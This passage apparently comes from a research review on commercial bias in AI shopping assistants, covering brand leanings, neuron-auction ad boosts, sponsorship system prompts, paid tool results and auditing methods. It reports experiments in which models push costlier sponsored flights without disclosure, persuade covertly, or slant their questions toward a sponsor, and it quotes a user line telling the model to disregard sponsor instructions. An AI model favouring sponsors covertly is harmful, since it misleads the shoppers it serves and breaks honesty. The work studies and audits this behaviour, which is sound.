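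The averages combine models that behaved very differently. At the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude Sonnet. Chu and Hou also report that brand explained 1.2% of the variation in rankings, while price, rating and reviews explained 82.4%. These shares depend on how much the products differed, and the brand's share would have been far larger if they had hardly differed.

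In one test, Monaco and colleagues changed only the names on one of five product pages. The page ranked 0.44 places higher with its real brand and product name than with invented ones. With a less popular real brand and an invented product name, it ranked 0.19 places higher than with both names invented. A better-known brand did no better than a less-known one, so the advantage depended on whether the model recognised the name rather than on its fame. Chu and Hou could not have seen this because each of their comparisons included only one real brand.

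A brand preference will therefore look largest when two coffee machines suit everyone equally. This makes matched products a sensitive test for a leaning but a poor guide to how often the leaning changes what people buy, since real products are seldom so evenly matched.

### The app and the API

Parikh, Monaco and colleagues, and Chu and Hou all reached the models through APIs, while most shoppers use an app or a website. To check whether websites and APIs give the same results, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent their 117 shopping questions to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, and sent each question to the matching API a fraction of a second after the website had answered. On average, the website and API answers shared only 12.0% of their cited web domains for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Two answers from the same website shared 26.0% for ChatGPT and 29.8% for Gemini, so chance variation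 explains only part of the difference between website and API.

The comparison covered cited sources, so it doesn't show that the recommended products differed as much. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also could not confirm which model was behind the ChatGPT website, so they do not attribute the gap to the API alone. But an API test would clearly have missed GPT-4o's preference for its own name, which users of the app encountered.

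The websites also differ in how often they recommend products in the first person. ChatGPT used phrases such as "my pick" in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for the AI summaries in Google Search. A preference of the same size could influence shoppers more when the assistant presents it as a personal choice, though this audit did not measure what people bought.

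### What each kind of access added

| What the researchers had | What they could learn |
|---|---|
| Replies from finished models | Which brands models pick, and that Anthropic's models recommend Claude |
| Final weights | How probable each brand is as an answer, without drawing samples |
| Pretrained and final weights | That Nemotron's brand preferences shifted at some point after pretraining |
| A checkpoint after each stage | That the largest shift in brand probabilities came during preference training |
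| Published training data | That the preference pairs contain almost no recommendations of the usual picks |
| Training data and the means to retrain | For giving in to users, that swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses the effect |

These studies measured brand preferences from log-probabilities, which are outputs that some commercial services supply to customers who never see the weights. The researchers didn't look for the preferences in a model's activations, so the studies don't show whether a probe or a sparse autoencoder would have found the preference for Brooks. They do show that an auditor can learn a good deal about a leaning without either tool. Someone with only the final weights of Olmo 3 could measure its preferences accurately, but couldn't tell whether they came from the pretraining text, the preference pairs or a deliberate addition.

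### Preference, intent and harm

It's unlikely that anyone arranged for all these models to prefer Brooks. Competing labs' models converge on the same brands, so a sponsor would have had to influence every lab or the models that the labs' models learn from. Google's models do not promote Chrome. The Olmo models, whose preference data is public, showed a similar shift even though that data contains almost no brand recommendations.

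But this reasoning applies only to preferences that many labs share. If only one company's models favour something, an auditor can't tell from the answers alone whether the company intended it. Anthropic could have trained its models to recommend Claude, or the models could associate their own name with good things, and the auditor would see 92% either way. Answers that someone had paid for would look the same too. The company's training data and internal documents would be better evidence, although even the data might not mention the product.

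These studies also don't show that users are worse off. Parikh's questions leave out the user's budget and needs, so no answer is clearly wrong. When Monaco and colleagues put a short description of the buyer before the question, the advantage of popular brands shrank, significantly for two of the three descriptions. Shoppers who explain what they want may therefore get less biased advice than the audits found.

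Rienecker and colleagues tried to judge models' recommendations against an outside standard and found that GPT-4o and Gemini favoured American companies and places. Nine of the ten cities GPT-4o recommended most for a weekend away were American, whereas the cities with the most international visitors are mostly in Asia. But the questions were in English, and many English speakers would find a weekend in Bangkok impractical. The researchers' comparison for running shoes is better because it uses worldwide sales, but sales don't show which shoe suits a particular runner either.

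In the experiment with identical skincare products, following the models' advice would not have led a shopper to a product with worse specifications. But the models never recommended any of the nine invented brands, which stood in for new companies. A preference can keep new competitors out of the market without harming users, and an auditor who looks only for bad advice would miss this effect.

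## Commercial influence added on purpose, and where it can be inspected

An assistant may recommend coffee machine A because its developer trained it to, because software alters the model's internal computation to favour A while it writes, because hidden instructions favour A, or because A's maker paid for a place in the material the assistant reads. The shopper may see the same recommendation each time. Only training changes the weights, but an auditor with a copy of them can compare the assistant with that copy even when the influence comes from elsewhere.

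| Where the influence is | What someone with the weights can check |
|---|---|
| Trained weights | Which product the model picks, and whether an earlier version picked it less often |
| Activations altered while the model runs | Whether the live service picks A more often than an unmodified copy does |
| The operator's instructions | Whether the copy favours A without them, and how readily it follows instructions of this kind |
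| Retrieved or sponsored content | How the copy's answer changes when the paid item is missing |

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

$$P(A \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(A \mid do(\varnothing), u, c)$$

Here u is the user's preferences, c is the conversation, π is whatever someone did to promote A, and ∅ means nobody did anything. An outsider can estimate the first probability by asking the assistant many times. The second is harder to estimate, because the outsider never sees the assistant without the influence. If the influence comes from outside the weights, an auditor can estimate the second probability by running a clean copy of the model. If the influence came from training, the copy has it too, and the auditor needs an earlier version.

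The definition covers paid advertising, platforms favouring their own products, and outsiders manipulating the assistant without the platform's help. Qiu and Mei point out that these can look alike in the assistant's answers but need different remedies, namely disclosure, competition law and better security.

### Influence trained into the weights

A trained leaning is present in every copy of the model's weights, including copies that customers run on their own computers. That would suit a company that wants to promote its own products for years, but it suits an advertising business less well, because advertisers come and go and may want to bid on a single question. Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, reject training as impractical for this reason.

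An auditor can use all the methods described so far to look for a trained leaning, but the timing of the audit matters. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) showed that a planted advertising leaning can stay dormant until a user finetunes the model.

### Neuron Auctions

Yun and colleagues propose that a platform sell advertisers a temporary boost for their brands inside its language model. Each layer of the model contains a feed-forward network, which computes thousands of intermediate values called neurons. Some of these neurons make a particular brand name more likely to come next. The platform finds them in advance and amplifies them while the model answers, without changing the user's question.

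To find a brand's neurons, the team write several fill-in-the-blank sentences that the brand name completes. They then score each neuron i by how much it contributes to the log-probability of the name:

$$\text{score}_i=\sum_{t}\int_0^{a_t} L_t'(z)\,dz$$

Here $a_t$ is the neuron's normal activation just before the t-th token of the brand name, $L_t(z)$ is the log-probability of that token when the neuron is set to z, and $L_t'(z)$ is the rate at which that log-probability changes with z. The integral adds up the effect of turning the neuron up from zero to its normal value, and the team approximate it in 20 steps. The sum covers names with several tokens, such as "Hyatt", which Qwen3 splits into "Hy" and "att".

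They average the scores over the sentences and subtract the neuron's average score for competing brands. A neuron that scores 0.8 for coffee machine A and 0.7 for its rivals probably promotes coffee machines in general, and its net score is only 0.1. A neuron that scores 0.5 for A and 0.1 for the rivals has a net score of 0.4, so it ranks higher. Before each auction, a second subtraction lowers the rank of neurons that strongly affect another bidder's brand, whether they promote or suppress it.

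The platform then takes the top k neurons for each brand and multiplies their activations by a factor λ each time the model produces a token. Amplifying many neurons at once can make the model break down, so the platform scales down all the activations in the layer until their vector has its original length. This rescaling also weakens every neuron that nobody paid to boost. For example, if a layer had only two neurons, with activations (3, 4), doubling the first would give (6, 4), and rescaling would give about (4.2, 2.8).

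Advertisers choose k from a menu of prices. In one example, a user asks where to donate after a humanitarian crisis. With no boost, the answer mentions the Red Cross briefly. With 200 neurons boosted, it gives more detail and a link to the charity's website, and with 700 it mentions the Red Cross much earlier.

Yun and colleagues tested 100 two-brand combinations on three models, Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-8B and Llama-3-8B, with up to 800 neurons per brand. They also tested 20 three-brand combinations on Qwen3-4B. The more neurons they amplified for a brand, the more often the model mentioned it. Amplifying a rival's neurons had much less effect on how often the model mentioned the brand. They used an amplification factor of 2.0 throughout, after trying several factors on 30 of the combinations. The effect was weak at 1.5 or below, and at 3.0 the model often just repeated the brand names.

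The method seems to control brand mentions more dependably than the steering vectors in earlier sections controlled behaviour, but mentions are an easier target. Parikh found that the brand a model mentions often differs from the one it picks, and Yun and colleagues mostly counted mentions. They also reported their main results on a normalised scale, which shows the pattern but not how many extra mentions an advertiser would get. In the auction, a language model estimated how likely users were to click and how good the answers were, so no real shoppers took part.

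### What the stored weights would show

Neuron Auctions leave the stored weights unchanged. An auditor who subtracted a reference model's weights from them would therefore find no trace of the boost, and a probe or sparse autoencoder applied to the stored model would show ordinary activations. Anyone who runs an unmodified copy also avoids the boost.

Repeating the scoring on the copy would not help much. It would identify neurons that promote A, but Yun and colleagues found such neurons in open-weight models that nobody had tampered with. Their presence shows that a boost is possible, but not whether a company applies one.

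The copy is more useful as a reference model. An auditor can ask the copy and the live service the same shopping questions and count how often each picks A. A gap could come from amplified neurons, but also from hidden instructions or a newer version of the model. To attribute it to amplified neurons, the auditor would have to inspect the software that runs the model, or record the live activations and compare them with the copy's on the same text. Yun and colleagues did not test either kind of audit.

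A company could also make such a boost permanent by doubling the weights that carry each neuron's output, which has nearly the same effect as doubling the neuron, apart from the rescaling. The influence would then be in the weights, and subtracting the original model's weights would show that a few hundred sets of them had exactly doubled.

No company is known to sell this kind of boost. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented commercial system that auctions places inside generated text.

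### Instructions from the operator

Instructing a model to favour sponsors is much simpler than amplifying its neurons. The company that operates an assistant usually starts each conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not see. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to set up a flight-booking assistant and suggest, but not require, that it favour certain sponsoring airlines. The assistant had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's existing preference for particular airlines could not explain the results.

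Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

In another test, the user asked to book a flight on a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and on average 65% of the replies that did so did not disclose the sponsorship.

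In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI. They also tried adding a short request to the user's message. The table gives the share of replies that recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
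| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

Maier and colleagues credit the comparison table for reducing the effect, but the request for the table also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That rule alone removed most of the effect, so the table may add little. Such a rule is also easier to state for flights than for coffee machines, where buyers care about more than price.

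The operator was less successful at undoing the influence. When Maier and colleagues changed the system prompt to tell GPT-4o to act only for the customer, its sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%. Wu and colleagues found that many models responded to such an instruction, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended the sponsored flight more often than before, in many cases over 90% of the time.

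The rates depend heavily on which model grades the replies. Maier and colleagues had three language models grade the same 1,000 replies, and the share judged to recommend the sponsored flight ranged from 47% to 71%. The effect of the comparison request varied little between graders.

Anyone with the weights can run these experiments on an open model before using it, by writing a sponsorship instruction and seeing how far the model follows it. Results for the ten open-weight models ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. This measures how easily an operator could sway the model, but an auditor needs the system prompt to see what a particular operator has written.

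### What sponsored recommendations do to shoppers

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured the effect on people in two preregistered experiments, recording their predictions before collecting the data. Each of the 2,012 participants used either a search engine or a chatbot to choose a book from the catalogue, in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. The chatbot ran on one of five models, assigned at random.

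| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

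Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Most participants noticed none, and only 22% of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported any. The labels and warning lowered sponsored choices by about six points, but the change was not statistically significant.

Salvi and colleagues used the same five models in every chatbot condition, so the jump from 26.8% to 61.2% came from the instructions. An auditor who examined the models' weights would have found no difference between the neutral chatbot and the persuasive one. Counting choices of sponsored books would have worked far better, though the auditor would need the list of those books. By the formula used for the coffee machines, about ten independent choices are enough to tell 61% from the 20% expected by chance.

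It is less clear that the participants were worse off. When they could swap their book for a dollar, those the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. In the persuasion conditions, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points after they learned which books were sponsored.

An assistant can also favour a sponsor through the questions it asks. Suppose coffee machine A brews faster, machine B makes better coffee, and both are equally quiet. An assistant that asks only whether the buyer cares more about speed or quiet will tend to recommend A. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with simulated shoppers and a separate recommender that did not know who the sponsor was. Explicitly telling the assistant asking the questions to leave out the rival's main strength raised sponsored choices from 40% to 70%,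 but telling it that the platform would benefit from one product changed nothing.

Li's test had only 40 cases, all built on one template, but it shows how an audit could miss a slant. A language-model judge rated the recommendations in 20 of the slanted conversations, and marked every one consistent with what the shopper had said. The same judge detected the slant when Li asked it whether the question had covered the important trade-off. An auditor should therefore examine the whole conversation as well as the final recommendation.

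### Paid content that the assistant retrieves

Many assistants search the web or call outside tools before they answer, and a seller can pay to influence what comes back. Qiu and Mei describe a system in which advertisers' bids affect which documents the model reads. The answer would look like ordinary advice. To find the bias, an auditor would need the search index or its ranking scores, which outsiders can rarely get. The choice of tool can matter even more. If an assistant consults only one travel site, hotels listed only on other sites never come up.

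Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (*Ads for Agents*, 2026) looked for advertising in tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to outside services. Of the 101,363 open servers they reached in November 2026, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of ads. This count is a lower bound because they could not inspect servers that require a login.

Advertising is therefore rare in these tools, but the tools seldom label it clearly. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads the team collected carried an explicit sponsored label, and about 65% of the links hid their destination. Any label reaches the model as ordinary text, which the model may leave out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, but the undisclosed sponsorships in the flight experiments give reason to worry. The team proposes a standard tag for paid items that the user's software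 could display regardless of what the model writes.

Running an unmodified copy of a model doesn't prevent this influence, because any model that calls the tool receives the same ad. But an auditor can use the copy to measure the ad's effect by saving what the tool returned, deleting the paid item from a second version, and giving the model each version many times to see how much its recommendation changes. The auditor should save results for realistic questions, because the ads changed substantially when Pouryousef and colleagues added an intention to buy to a question without changing its subject.

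### What the companies say about advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), last updated in August, sets the policy that ads appear only to adults on the Free and Go plans, are always labeled, stay visually separate from the answer and do not influence it. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and interactions with ads, and keeps them away from sensitive topics such as health and politics.

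According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), a custom language-model system interprets the conversation, runs the auctions and serves the ads. If that system is separate from the model that writes the answers, an inspector could learn little about which ads people see, even with access to the answering model's weights.

Qiu and Mei compiled the official positions of other companies as of May 2026:

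| Assistant | Stated policy |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads appear below the answer, with a short explanation of how they relate to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads can appear above or below the overview and, in some markets, within it |
| Meta AI | Conversations may affect which ads people see on Meta's platforms; Meta discloses no paid placement in the answers |
| Perplexity | Users can buy products directly, but advertisers cannot pay to appear among them |
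| Claude | No ads, no influence from advertisers and no unsolicited product placements |

Outsiders can partly test OpenAI's promise that ads do not affect answers. Users on the Free plan can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer daily messages, so an auditor could ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads and compare the recommendations. A difference would be hard to reconcile with the promise. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that the promise holds, since a company could apply the same influence to both groups.

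Ads and answers may also become harder to tell apart. In September 2026, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which it announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Users who click an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. They would presumably expect the agent to favour its sponsor, but Salvi and colleagues found that a warning and clear labels did little to make a persuasive chatbot less persuasive.

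Most of these policies concern money from advertisers, so a company can comply with them even if its assistant favours the company's own products. Anthropic's ad-free policy, for example, does not explain why its models named Claude so often when Parikh asked for an AI assistant.
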